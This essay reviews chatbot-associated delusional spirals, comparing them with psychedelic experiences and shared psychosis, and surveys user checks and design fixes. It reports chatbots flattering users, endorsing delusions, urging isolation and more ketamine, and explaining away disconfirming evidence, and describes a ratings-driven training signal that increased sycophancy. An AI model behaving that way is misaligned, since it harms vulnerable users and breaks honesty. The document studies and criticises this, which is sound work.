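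Brooks's story helped James, a man in upstate New York who believed that ChatGPT was alive and had spent $900 on a computer to free it from OpenAI. James kept the plan secret in case the company shut the chatbot down. A few paragraphs into the New York Times article about Brooks, he recognised what had happened to him. The article described a stranger whose conversations had followed the same course, which made it hard for James to regard his own as unique. It did not refute his belief directly, and he might have dismissed a friend who tried to.

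A chatbot that called itself Solara told Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, that she had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives and that they would finally be together in this one. In OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), she recalls asking repeatedly whether this was real, and the chatbot never backed down. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that she went to a beach one April evening to meet the soulmate, but nobody came. She now believes that ChatGPT drew her into a spiral. But a failed prediction does not always free someone, and when ChatGPT's advice failed Eugene Torres, he came to believe a new story from it.

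Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had experienced a delusional spiral. Many had started with practical tasks, and some came to see the chatbot as an "intellectual authority". A poster about the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), reports that participants had rejected the concerns of people around them, including family. Looking back, one said, "I was just wrong." Some took up activities that didn't involve technology, but another participant planned to keep using chatbots because they made work so productive.

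Brooks and James now help moderate the Human Line's support group, which has around 200 members. James told NPR that members disagree with him and reply slowly, which ChatGPT did not. Recovery can be partial. Dex, another moderator, said that some people who recently came out of a spiral still speak with reverence about their own chatbot. Dex's wife had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, and their marriage ended. He joined the group hoping to learn how to reconnect with her, but has since given up that hope.

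We can't learn how often people recover or what helps most from a support group's accounts, because people who still believe have little reason to join and those who recovered quickly may not need to. The reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed have a similar limitation. Loss of insight, meaning that the person doesn't recognise that something is wrong, was much more common in reports by relatives and friends than in self-reports.

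Those reports contain some of the few figures on duration. Among the 84 that said how long symptoms had lasted, the median was four months, and the middle half ranged from 1.5 to 9 months. The median doesn't show how long delusions typically last, because only 102 of the 185 reports clearly described delusions, and some people still had symptoms when the report was made. Eight reports mentioned recovery and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms, but most of the others did not make the outcome clear. The raters also often disagreed about whether a report described recovery (kappa 0.35).

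No published study appears to have followed people from the start of a chatbot-related delusion and measured their certainty at fixed intervals. Ms. A's delusions returned after three months, but her case can't show whether the old belief had survived in a weaker form or the conditions of her first episode had produced it again.

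## How far does the comparison between psychedelics and chatbots hold?

Someone who leaves an ayahuasca ceremony believing in a spirit world has had to rethink what kinds of beings exist, and so has someone who decides that a chatbot is alive. Pollak and colleagues base their comparison on this experience. They call it "philosophical vertigo", meaning that people lose their usual way of deciding what is real.

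### Philosophical vertigo

Philosophical vertigo has three components. Ontological shock is a rapid reassessment of what kinds of things exist. Epistemic destabilisation is a loss of agreement about which sources to trust and what counts as evidence. Affective saturation is a pervasive feeling that everything is meaningful and urgent, as if the world were about to change hugely.

Pollak and colleagues describe two routes to this state. One is public, as news, advertising and warnings about deepfakes may unsettle people who have never used a chatbot. The other is private conversation with a chatbot, through the "virtual psychopharmacology" of its persona, memory and warmth. The routes could reinforce each other. For example, an employee whose colleagues seriously debate machine consciousness may be quicker to see a mind in her own chatbot after a surprising conversation. Private conversations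 might also change how people form beliefs in general, much as Borkel and colleagues suggest that psychedelics can change a person's standards of evidence.

The paper offers a framework and no new data. It treats AI-associated delusions as the extreme end of a milder shift across the population, but nobody has measured that shift. Shanahan works for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and owns shares in it, and Pollak and Morrin have received grants from OpenAI. AI companies might prefer to see the delusions attributed to a whole culture rather than to their products, although Pollak and colleagues do name design features as a possible cause.

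Another difficulty is that vertigo means losing certainty, while people like Allan Brooks gained it. Pollak and colleagues suggest that confident opinions may be a symptom of vertigo too. But if both doubt and certainty count as signs, almost any reaction to AI would fit. One of their hypotheses is easier to test. They expect older people to find it more unsettling to start seeing AI as conscious, because they grew up with a firmer distinction between people and machines.

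### Ontological shock after psychedelics

The theologian Paul Tillich used the term "ontological shock" for confronting the possibility of not existing. The psychiatrist John Mack later applied it to people who reported alien abductions, and psychedelic researchers now use it for the distress that can follow when a drug overturns someone's picture of reality.

*Navigating groundlessness* reports interviews about this distress with 26 people, chosen from a survey of 608 who had had lasting difficulties after taking a psychedelic. Eight of the 26 had moved from a materialist, atheist outlook to a spiritual one, while two had instead adopted a more scientific outlook to get out of the crisis. Fifteen had felt that the world or they themselves were unreal, and twelve couldn't stop trying to make sense of what had happened. Only two described spiritual grandiosity. In *Practitioner perspectives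 on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic experiences*, practitioners who help people after such experiences also reported existential struggle more than any other difficulty.

Most of these people had become less sure of what was real, which is close to the opposite of unearned conviction. One interviewee does resemble Brooks. After taking LSD, nitrous oxide and cannabis, she was "slightly convinced" that the CIA would come for her because her new knowledge was so esoteric. But the researchers selected people for their confusion, so they would have excluded anyone who left a session certain of a revelation.

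### Delusional mood and apophany

Psychiatrists have described how uncertainty can turn into certainty. Karl Jaspers called the first stage delusional mood. For example, a person's living room looks the same as before, but it seems to have a new, uncanny meaning that she can't explain. In the next stage, which Klaus Conrad called apophany, the hidden meaning seems to reveal itself. Ritunnano and Bortolotti (2021), in *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, explain that Conrad regarded this as an "Aha-Erlebnis", or aha experience, which relieves the earlier dread. One of Jaspers's patients suddenly realised that a "Miss L." was behind years of suffering and felt "as if scales had fallen from my eyes". A person might therefore hold on to a delusion partly because it ended an unbearable state.

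A chatbot can offer someone in a delusional mood an explanation within seconds, at any hour. Eugene Torres may have been in such a mood when he told ChatGPT that he sensed a wrongness about the world, though one remark is not enough to show it. ChatGPT soon told him about souls trapped in false systems. Most reported cases start differently. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical course in which unusual beliefs develop gradually after everyday use, and hallucinations and disorganised thinking are rare. This description is based on press and case reports, so it may not hold for unreported cases.

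Carhart-Harris and Friston note that the psychedelic state resembles early psychosis more than chronic schizophrenia. Even if chatbot cases also resemble early psychosis, they may not resemble the psychedelic state, because psychedelics may resemble psychosis mainly in how the world looks and feels, and chatbot cases mainly in what people believe. Pollak and colleagues also see a similar state in some people with temporal lobe epilepsy, who write at great length about cosmic questions and feel that a revelation is always near. If a seizure disorder can also produce this state, the likeness between chatbots and psychedelics is weak evidence that they work in the same way.

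### The two side by side

The table compares a typical session on psilocybin or LSD with the kind of chatbot conversation that appears in case reports.

| Feature | Psychedelic session | Long chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Within about two hours of the dose | Usually gradual, over days or weeks |
| Duration | About 4 to 12 hours | No set limit; three weeks for Brooks |
| Cause | A chemical acting on brain receptors | Words, often alongside lost sleep |
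| Source of the ideas | The person's own mind, expectations and companions | User and chatbot together |
| Ending | The drug wears off | The user has to stop |
| Other people | Often present | Usually absent |
| Common new beliefs | Plants or the universe are conscious; other realms exist | The user has a mission or a great discovery; the AI is sentient |

A psychedelic trip and a chatbot conversation end differently, which may matter a great deal. *Bridging the Gap?*, a comparison of psychotic and psychedelic states, suggests that people whose perceptions stay strange for a long time may develop delusions to explain them, whereas a drug's effects usually subside within hours. A chatbot user can return to the same conversation the next morning. But distress after a psychedelic can last much longer than the drug's effects. About a third of the 608 people in the survey of lasting difficulties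 said they had struggled for more than a year.

People who take a psychedelic in company may still lack support afterwards. Of the 26 people interviewed about ontological shock, 20 had taken the drug with others present, but 14 of the 26 later became isolated. The isolation was worse for those who felt unable to talk to anyone about the experience. Someone who forms a belief with a chatbot may have nobody with them during the conversations or afterwards.

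One similarity is that psychedelic users and chatbot users may both come to see minds in more things. But Nayak and colleagues found that psilocybin users still disagreed, on average, that man-made objects could be conscious. Belief in conscious AI is also fairly common without a delusional spiral. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious.

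Beliefs formed with chatbots are more often about the user than beliefs formed on psychedelics are. In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, discussions of science fiction led a user to believe that they had supernatural powers and that others were watching them. Part of this difference may come from the questions researchers asked, since the psychedelic surveys covered plants, spirits and the universe but not whether respondents thought they had been chosen for a mission.

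### Is the chatbot more like the drug or the guide?

Unlike a drug, a chatbot adapts to suit what the person has just said. In this respect, it is more like the guide at a psychedelic ceremony than the drug. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, this feedback made delusional spirals more common.

If a psychedelic loosens beliefs, as REBUS proposes, someone who takes one should be easier for anyone to persuade, including a sceptical friend. If a chatbot's warmth and memory only make a user trust the chatbot more, a sceptical friend should have no more influence on that user than usual.

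Brooks's case fits the second prediction better, since he dismissed his brother's warning but accepted Gemini's verdict. The conspiracy experiments also fit it better, since chatbots more easily persuaded people who trusted AI. But Brooks's case is weak evidence because his brother said Brooks seemed manic, whereas Gemini assessed the theory itself. In a fair comparison, the brother and the chatbot would make the same argument.

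### Shared delusion

*Folie à deux*, a delusion shared between two people, offers a drug-free comparison. The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret described it in 1877. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* summarises the classic account, in which a dominant person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to a healthy person who lives closely with them in isolation from others. The second person's delusion fades soon after the two separate.

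The evidence fits this account only partly. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 published cases. All but one of the pairs were spouses or close relatives, and 27 pairs (64%) were socially isolated. But 12 of the 42 people who had supposedly caught a delusion had another disorder of their own, such as schizophrenia or depression. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the first person may only have triggered an illness that would have developed anyway. Doctors treated only eight of the 42 with separation alone. Separation might have worked for the rest, but the same researchers had earlier found that symptoms sometimes persisted after it. If chatbot cases are similar, stopping the conversations would help some people and leave others ill.

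Nielsen and Osler object that the comparison is only figurative, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The user also often supplies the first odd idea, as Ms. A did. *Hallucinating with AI* avoids this problem by describing a delusion that emerges from the exchange rather than passing from one side to the other. This description fits the chat logs better, since Mehta and colleagues found influence in both directions.

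Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, defend a modified version of the comparison. They argue that a chatbot doesn't need to believe anything to sustain a user's belief, because coherent and responsive replies are enough. Users may treat a chatbot's objections as mere procedure because, unlike a friend, it doesn't risk a friendship by objecting. In one of their examples, a chatbot states that it doesn't really understand the user, who concludes that its makers must be restricting what it can say.

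This could explain why disclaimers sometimes fail, but the argument is philosophical and they did not test it on users. Brooks's case is a counterexample to its strongest form, because it was Gemini's answer that convinced him, and Gemini had nothing at stake either.

### Gurus and high-control groups

Pollak and colleagues also compare chatbots with charismatic teachers, cults and controlling partners. They argue that in all of these relationships, unusual beliefs can develop when closeness combines with unequal power and little outside checking. Some of the chatbot cases have these features. Torres, for example, withdrew from other people on ChatGPT's advice.

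A chatbot user has more control than a guru's follower, though. A guru can punish a follower or demand money and obedience, while a chatbot user, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, can give the chatbot new instructions or start a fresh conversation. A sycophantic chatbot also tends to follow the user's ideas, whereas a cult leader expects people to give theirs up. The comparison with a cult fits better once a user has joined an online spiral community, where other members can reward belief and discourage doubt.

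### Mania and brief psychosis

Mania would explain several features that the psychedelic comparison does not. It can bring grand plans, rapid speech and little need for sleep, and someone awake at three in the morning with an idea they believe will change the world may have only a chatbot to discuss it with. Au Yeung and colleagues report that the delusions in published cases are more often grandiose than paranoid. Two of Dohnány's colleagues have also seen a similar pattern of chatbot use in people with emerging mania and psychosis at British clinics.

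But mania does not explain why the beliefs seemed reasonable to people who weren't manic, such as Brooks's friends. The chatbot could also contribute by keeping someone awake and praising every new plan. If sleep and energy change before the long conversations begin, illness is the more likely starting point.

Nielsen and Osler offer another hypothesis, acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions appear suddenly without an obvious trigger and clear up within days or weeks. This may fit a few cases, but it conflicts with the gradual onset that Au Yeung and colleagues describe. It also conflicts with many of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, which described symptoms lasting for months.

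### Using a chatbot on psychedelics

Some people use both drugs and chatbots. Shah and Morrin's patient turned to ChatGPT after taking psilocybin mushrooms and other drugs. ChatGPT advised Torres to take more ketamine, so the drug and the chatbot may have strengthened each other's influence on him.

If psychedelics make people more suggestible, an agreeable chatbot could do more harm during a session than at other times. For the same reason, a chatbot that advised resting and putting off big decisions could be useful. But through text alone, it couldn't tell if someone had stopped answering because they were unconscious or had walked out into traffic, as a sober companion in the room could.

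No published trial appears to have tested psychedelics and chatbots together. Case reports cannot separate their effects, particularly when the person has also gone without sleep. Researchers could give volunteers psilocybin or a placebo and later randomly assign them to discuss the session with an agreeable chatbot, a more questioning one or a trained person. Weeks later, they would need to check which interpretations the volunteers still believed.

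### What carries over from drug research

A strong feeling of truth can accompany a false idea. This finding applies to chatbots because it comes partly from experiments with sober people and doesn't depend on any receptor. The warning from the psychedelic surveys about relying on people's memories of their old beliefs also applies, since people may look back on a delusional spiral as a turning point too. Chatbot researchers therefore need to record beliefs before heavy use begins.

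Estimates of how long beliefs formed on psychedelics last do not apply to beliefs formed with a chatbot, because a user may add to a theory every day, long after a psychedelic ceremony would have ended. Clinicians also can't assume that the timing of psychedelic therapy would suit someone coming out of a delusional spiral without evidence that long chatbot conversations make thinking more flexible for a time. Researchers can't assume that sudden insight plays a part either, since nobody appears to have measured it in people forming false beliefs with a chatbot.

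A more direct study would follow people who have recently begun long chatbot conversations about a theory of their own, along with people who use chatbots just as much for ordinary tasks. Each week, participants would report how sure they were of their ideas, whether any had come to them suddenly, and how much they had slept. They would also read a short argument against one of their beliefs, and researchers would tell them at random that it came from a chatbot or a person. If conviction usually rose after a sudden insight, that would support the comparison with psychedelics. If people changed their minds only when they thought the argument came from a chatbot, trust in the chatbot would be a better explanation. If conviction rose mainly after nights of little sleep, researchers should look first at mania.

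## How can a person check a conviction that came with a feeling of insight?

A belief that came with a feeling of insight may still be true, and the person may later find good grounds for it. Philosophers have discussed such beliefs most closely in connection with psychedelic therapy, because some patients seem to get better after a vision that may well be false.

### The comforting delusion objection

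In several trials, psychedelics eased the distress of people with terminal illnesses. Some of these patients came to feel strongly that consciousness continues after death. In 2015 the writer Michael Pollan asked whether the therapy was "foisting a comforting delusion on the sick and dying". Letheby (2021), in *Naturalistic Entheogenics*, turns this worry into an argument:

1. Naturalism is true: the mind is physical, and there are no gods, angels or souls.
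2. If the epistemic status of psychedelic therapy is poor, meaning roughly that it works by giving people false or unfounded beliefs, we should hesitate to recommend it.
3. If naturalism is true, the epistemic status of the therapy is poor.
4. Therefore, we should hesitate to recommend it.

Some people accept the conclusion. Others reject naturalism, as the scholar of religion Huston Smith did when he wrote that these drugs reveal another reality. Still others think relieving suffering matters more than having true beliefs. Letheby finds both naturalism and the concern for truth plausible, so he disputes the third premise. He argues that the therapy works mainly by changing how patients see themselves, not by persuading them that the universe is conscious.

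His evidence is that some patients recover without any supernatural vision. A person can also score highly on the standard questionnaire for mystical experience without coming to believe anything supernatural. Pollan did so after taking psilocybin. In one online survey, psychological insight predicted improvements in depression and anxiety better than mystical experience did.

Some patients may leave with an unfounded belief as a side effect even if Letheby is right about how the therapy works. The same worry applies if naturalism is false and Smith is right about another reality, because a patient whose only evidence for that reality is a vision still lacks good grounds for the conviction.

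She could become less confident in the idea without giving it up. Letheby points out in *Philosophy of Psychedelic Therapy* that reliable knowledge doesn't require removing all doubt, and that people can still try to work out which answer is probably true.

### Are insights about oneself any safer?

Patients also have insights about their own minds, such as discovering a desire they had hidden from themselves. Letheby accepts that some of these are "placebo insights", which help people feel better even though they are false. He thinks the drug experience alone never justifies such a belief, but that careful reflection afterwards can.

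In *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, Caporuscio (2022) objects that this reasoning gives beliefs about oneself no special advantage. She imagines Maria, who comes out of a psychedelic session with three new beliefs: that she deeply wants to be close to other people, that a relative she thought greedy is really anxious, and that all moments in time are equally real. In each case, loosening her old assumptions could have led Maria toward the truth or away from it, and she can think over all three beliefs when sober.

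Caporuscio sees a different advantage, which is that people can make some beliefs about themselves true. Maria has spent years thinking of herself as independent and keeping her distance from others. She opens up to her companions during the session, keeps doing so over the following months, and comes to enjoy it. The belief she formed about herself in the session may have become true only by the end of the year. Treating her relative as anxious might change him slightly, but nothing she does can affect the nature of time. Caporuscio therefore thinks the months after a session matter more for putting a belief into practice than for checking whether it was true.

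This doesn't mean that Maria had good grounds for her belief on the day. It also applies only to what she can become, since she can't make it true that she was lonely as a child. But those months can still give her evidence, because if she arranges to see friends every week and dreads it each time, she has a reason to think she was wrong. Caporuscio also warns that harmful beliefs can fulfil themselves, so someone who leaves a bad trip convinced that she can never be happy may live in a way that makes the belief true.

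Insights that people get about themselves from a chatbot need the same caution. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, affirming replies made people more convinced that they were in the right. Someone who acts on that feeling may lose a friend and take the loss as proof that the friend was never loyal.

### A discovery that anyone could check

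Fink (2022), in *Psychedelics Favour Understanding Rather Than Knowledge*, separates how people discover an idea from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé reportedly got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream about a snake eating its own tail, but chemists needed other evidence to accept it. Fink thinks psychedelics can likewise supply ideas but can hardly ever justify them. A long record of being right might justify trusting a way of forming beliefs, but a few doses can't establish one.

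The same distinction applies to chatbots. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in a casual post on X that he had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. He had used the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports. The disproof was correct, though a stranger might have taken the post for another chatbot-assisted delusion.

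The conjecture is about polynomial functions, which turn some numbers into others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial function can always recover the original numbers from the results.

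Alpöge's function turns three numbers, x, y and z, into three others. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) gives two different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), that both produce (−1/4, 0, 0). No function can undo this, because the output doesn't reveal which input it came from. The formula for the third output is:

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first input gives 0. The second gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. The other two outputs take a little more arithmetic, and some calculus shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere.

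Terence Tao, who had also commented on Allan Brooks's theory, called this "an extremely quick verification" in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). He added that nobody was likely to have found the function by brute force. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Others had posted computer checks on the day of the announcement.

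None of these checks relied on what the model had told Alpöge, so any flattery from it could not have affected the arithmetic. A false counterexample would almost certainly fail the arithmetic check, so passing it is strong evidence even for a claim that seemed very unlikely beforehand.

Brooks believed he could break encryption mainly because ChatGPT reported that he had. He could have asked a friend to encrypt a short message with standard software and keep the key secret, then tried to read the message. If he failed, he would not have shown that the method worked, however persuasive the explanation of it was.

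Few discoveries are this easy to check. Specialists can spend months checking a long proof, and a new theory in physics may need an experiment. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes the Leiden Declaration, in which 16 mathematicians warned against announcing AI-assisted results before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels. Alpöge's post came before any formal review, but it gave readers what they needed to check the result themselves, which someone with 200 pages of new terminology can't do.

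### How psychedelic therapists prepare people

To reduce the risks, psychedelic trials usually exclude people with a history of psychosis or bipolar disorder, and often those with a close family history of either. Letheby notes that recent trials had found psychedelics safe for screened and prepared volunteers in controlled conditions. Those results provide little evidence about safety for people the trials would have excluded.

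Matvey and Kelley (2022), in *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy*, want therapists to discuss with patients, before they consent, that the treatment could change what they believe about reality, and how common this is. They point out that patients often seem to like their new beliefs but might not have welcomed the change before treatment. They compare this with weight-loss surgery, where patients first have a psychiatric evaluation to see whether they are ready for life afterwards.

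Matvey and Kelley also recommend "epistemic humility", the attitude that nobody can be fully confident of any view about ultimate reality. They suggest this might help people hold new beliefs tentatively, but they report no test of it. The attitude suits questions about consciousness better than claims a person can test, such as a claim to have broken an encryption system.

A therapist or sober companion stays with the person during the session to keep them safe, and afterwards they discuss what happened, a process called integration. The companion's beliefs matter at both stages. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* describes an ayahuasca centre in Peru where facilitators and other guests suggested in group discussions that parts of a person's experience revealed demons. People then met demons in later sessions, and some turned to Catholicism for protection. The centre's teaching had helped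 produce the visions that seemed to confirm it. The same thing can happen when a user asks a chatbot to interpret a revelation it helped write.

### A gentle touch

*Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* proposes that therapists use a "gentle touch" and neither confirm nor dismiss a patient's revelation. Its main example is a man in a psilocybin trial for depression who felt himself become a baby whose mother was trying to smother him with a pillow. The scene "felt more real than the here and now", but he questioned it straight away. For two months he was free of depression and fairly untroubled by the scene. By six months the depression had returned, and he was preoccupied with whether the event had really happened.

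The researchers referred him for ten integration sessions. He came to think that whether the event had happened was "not the point at all" and instead asked what the scene meant to him. This seems to have helped him, but he is a single case and might have become less preoccupied anyway. This approach also left open whether the event had happened, which matters a great deal if a patient is thinking of accusing a parent.

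The proposal includes an exercise for patients who can't let the question go. They listen to one piece of music while imagining that the event happened, then to another while imagining that it was only symbolic, and notice how each feels. The instructions include a warning that this "cannot tell you which is true", which is important because a gut feeling made the scene convincing in the first place. Asking someone who was there is a better check, and the proposal assumes that patients will do so if they can.

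It also recommends that guides have had similar experiences, and suggests including guided psychedelic sessions in therapists' training. A guide with that experience may be easier to talk to, but could also be too ready to accept a revelation that resembles their own. No trial appears to have compared the gentle touch with ordinary integration.

### What helped after a worldview collapsed

For *Navigating groundlessness*, Argyri and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had struggled to make sense of reality after a psychedelic experience, and asked what had helped. Twenty-two mentioned "grounding" practices that drew their attention back to the body or their surroundings, such as yoga, swimming or walking barefoot on grass. The same number mentioned support from other people. Sixteen had benefited from practical help, including therapy, medication and a return to familiar routines.

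Seventeen people found it useful to think about the experience differently or get some distance from it. Max, for example, came to see his trip as a picture of his own state of mind rather than a fact about the universe. Others did better once they stopped needing an answer. But 15 benefited from reading or from drawing on what they already knew, so trying to understand the experience was not always harmful.

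Eighteen people had suffered from a lack of support or understanding. Fourteen described obsessive or escapist ways of coping that had made things worse, including nine who had taken more drugs. Max had searched for "some magical sentence" about the self and reality that would cure his anxiety. A chatbot can keep producing such sentences, so the search could be even harder to stop with one. Others' spiritual interpretations had harmed eight people. One guide blamed possession by an entity, which frightened a woman who was already struggling.

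These answers can't show what works, because there was no comparison group and people often recover with time whatever they do. Meditation helped some people but made others worse, and a few felt better after another psychedelic trip. Most of the interviewees were confused rather than convinced, so what calmed them might not weaken a firm belief.

### What a chatbot user can do

The table adapts these practices for chatbot users and adds two checks for claimed discoveries. "Tested" means researchers have measured an effect directly, and "plausible" means related evidence supports the advice.

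| Practice | Version for a chatbot user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Be especially careful with long, intense chats after past mania or psychosis | Plausible |
| Preparation and consent | Write down current beliefs before starting a long project on a big idea | Untested |
| Sober companion | Ask someone outside the chat to watch for lost sleep and sudden plans | Plausible |
| Integration | Show the idea to outside readers who know the subject | Plausible |
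| A fresh chat | Present the idea as someone else's, with no history or saved notes | Tested on chatbots' replies, not on users in a spiral |
| Advance test | Write down which result would prove the idea wrong | Untested in spirals |
| Sleep and breaks | Stop at a fixed time and stay away for several days | Plausible for health, untested as a check on beliefs |
| Delaying large decisions | Put off resigning, spending savings or ending a relationship | Untested |

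*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a guide by the writer eggsyntax, gives the most detailed advice on checking an idea in a fresh chat. It recommends using a new account with a different model or, failing that, turning off memory and personal settings. It advises users to upload the work without claiming it as their own and ask whether it is valid and new, and whether the mathematics is right. It also advises them to decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it.

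Some evidence supports presenting the idea to a chatbot as someone else's. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' finding that models agreed more readily with opinions stated in the first person than with similar opinions stated in the third. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were less sycophantic when users asked a question than when they made a statement. Saying you're a beginner probably doesn't help, since *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. A neutral question about a stranger's work is therefore better than "I think I've solved this, but I'm no expert."

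Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor check. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* cites work in which that question led models to abandon correct answers. If a chatbot changes its answer when the user sounds doubtful, it may just be agreeing with the user again.

A fresh chat can also wrongly endorse a weak idea or wrongly dismiss a sound one. *We are in the era of Science Slop* describes how Gemini 3.0 called a weak physics paper produced with GPT a breakthrough until it was told about earlier work. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that Claude, when asked about the Jacobian conjecture after Alpöge's announcement, replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Claude had not been given the function to check, so users should supply the complete work rather than just ask whether such a discovery is possible.

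Suppose the amateur mathematician from the first section asks a chatbot to check her proof in a fresh chat, and that it approves 80% of sound proofs and 40% of faulty ones. If her proof had a 1% chance of being sound beforehand, approval raises that to about 2%, and rejection lowers it to about 0.3%. Asking the same model again adds less than asking a second expert would, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

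The guide warns against taking a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which may explain it away. It also warns that the new chatbot could start to flatter the user in a long conversation. Brooks did paste replies from one chatbot into another, and he gave up his theory, but someone else might have been reassured.

Setting a test in advance makes it harder to explain away a failure. When security agencies ignored Brooks, ChatGPT explained their silence away. If he had written beforehand that he would drop the theory unless an independent cryptographer could reproduce the result, he would have found that explanation harder to accept. For scientific claims, the guide recommends publicly registering a prediction before running the experiment. One reader objected that plenty of good science involves no experiment, and suggested asking whether the person knows the current state of the field.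 That question is useful for outside readers, particularly in mathematics.

Outside readers need to know the subject to check an idea. Brooks's friends were enthusiastic about his theory, but that added little evidence because they couldn't check it. Friends can still notice that someone has stopped sleeping or is about to resign, so it makes sense to ask them about the person's behaviour, and to have an expert check the idea.

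Waiting before acting on a conviction reduces the harm if it is wrong, though it doesn't prove the conviction right. A correct theorem will still be correct next month, so a person who believes they have found one can wait before leaving a job they may not get back. Time may also change how good an idea seems. In the diary study, writers thought less of their aha ideas after six months, but physicists thought more of theirs. That study didn't test whether waiting weakens a delusion, and a user who spends the month talking to the same chatbot may become even more certain.

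### What families can do

No trial appears to have tested advice for the families of people in a delusional spiral. The psychedelic interviews suggest that relatives should listen and avoid adding their own interpretations. They can do this without agreeing. For example, a wife can tell her husband that she sees how much the discovery means to him, but doesn't know whether it is right and would like them to find someone who can check it.

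A stranger's story may be easier to accept than criticism from family. The article about Brooks helped James, who had tried to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. For one interviewee, reading that other people had come through similar crises was "lifesaving". Relatives could share such a story without insisting that the person's situation is the same.

Families also have to decide whether an unusual belief is a problem. In *What AI harm reduction can learn from psychedelic integration*, Evans (2025) recommends following William James in judging spiritual experiences by their "fruits", meaning whether they help a person to flourish. Evans, who also worked on the interview study, notes that some people feel less lonely after what they regard as an AI awakening, while others come away damaged. Looking at these effects can help a family judge how worried to be, but it can't show whether the belief is true,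 because people can find false beliefs comforting and true ones distressing.

If someone has hardly slept for days, has stopped taking prescribed medication or is talking about suicide or violence, the family should seek urgent medical help and discuss the person's theory later. Fear can keep people away from treatment. One interviewee, Youssef, avoided therapists for three months because he feared being detained in a psychiatric hospital. A relative can offer to go with the person and, if the person agrees, bring the chat logs. Ms. A's logs helped her psychiatrists trace how her beliefs had developed.

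## Which changes to chatbots would lower the risk?

The checks in the previous section depend on a user who still has some doubt, or a relative who notices that something is wrong. A company can change its chatbot for everyone, including people who would never check. It can make changes during training, in individual replies, as a conversation grows longer, or when a user seems to need help from another person. But any of these changes could also make the chatbot less useful to the great majority of users, who aren't deluded.

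### Training against sycophancy

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

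OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The update did well on the company's other automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release finished on 25 April. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to hold back a model whose personality or honesty seems wrong, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions.

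Restoring the earlier version of ChatGPT did not solve the problem. That version was back in use by 2 May, and Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May, so the April update can't explain what happened to him.

Ignoring users' ratings would not be enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that seemed likely to distort their beliefs, values or actions. But a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes rated the more distorting reply higher.

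OpenAI made a broader change to GPT-5 later in 2025, with help from more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies for the model to learn from. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an automated test on difficult mental health conversations rated 92% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies. OpenAI was testing its own product, however, and the clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of their ratings.

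A chatbot that resists users' delusions may also become colder. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between six chatbots and 30 invented users, whose stories drew on reported cases. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusional ideas in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% to 61% for four models that anyone can download. Claude was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5 (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2), but human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive, so the exact gap is uncertain. GPT-5.5's results still suggest that a chatbot can reject a belief without dismissing the user's feelings.

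### Claims of sentience and cosmic importance

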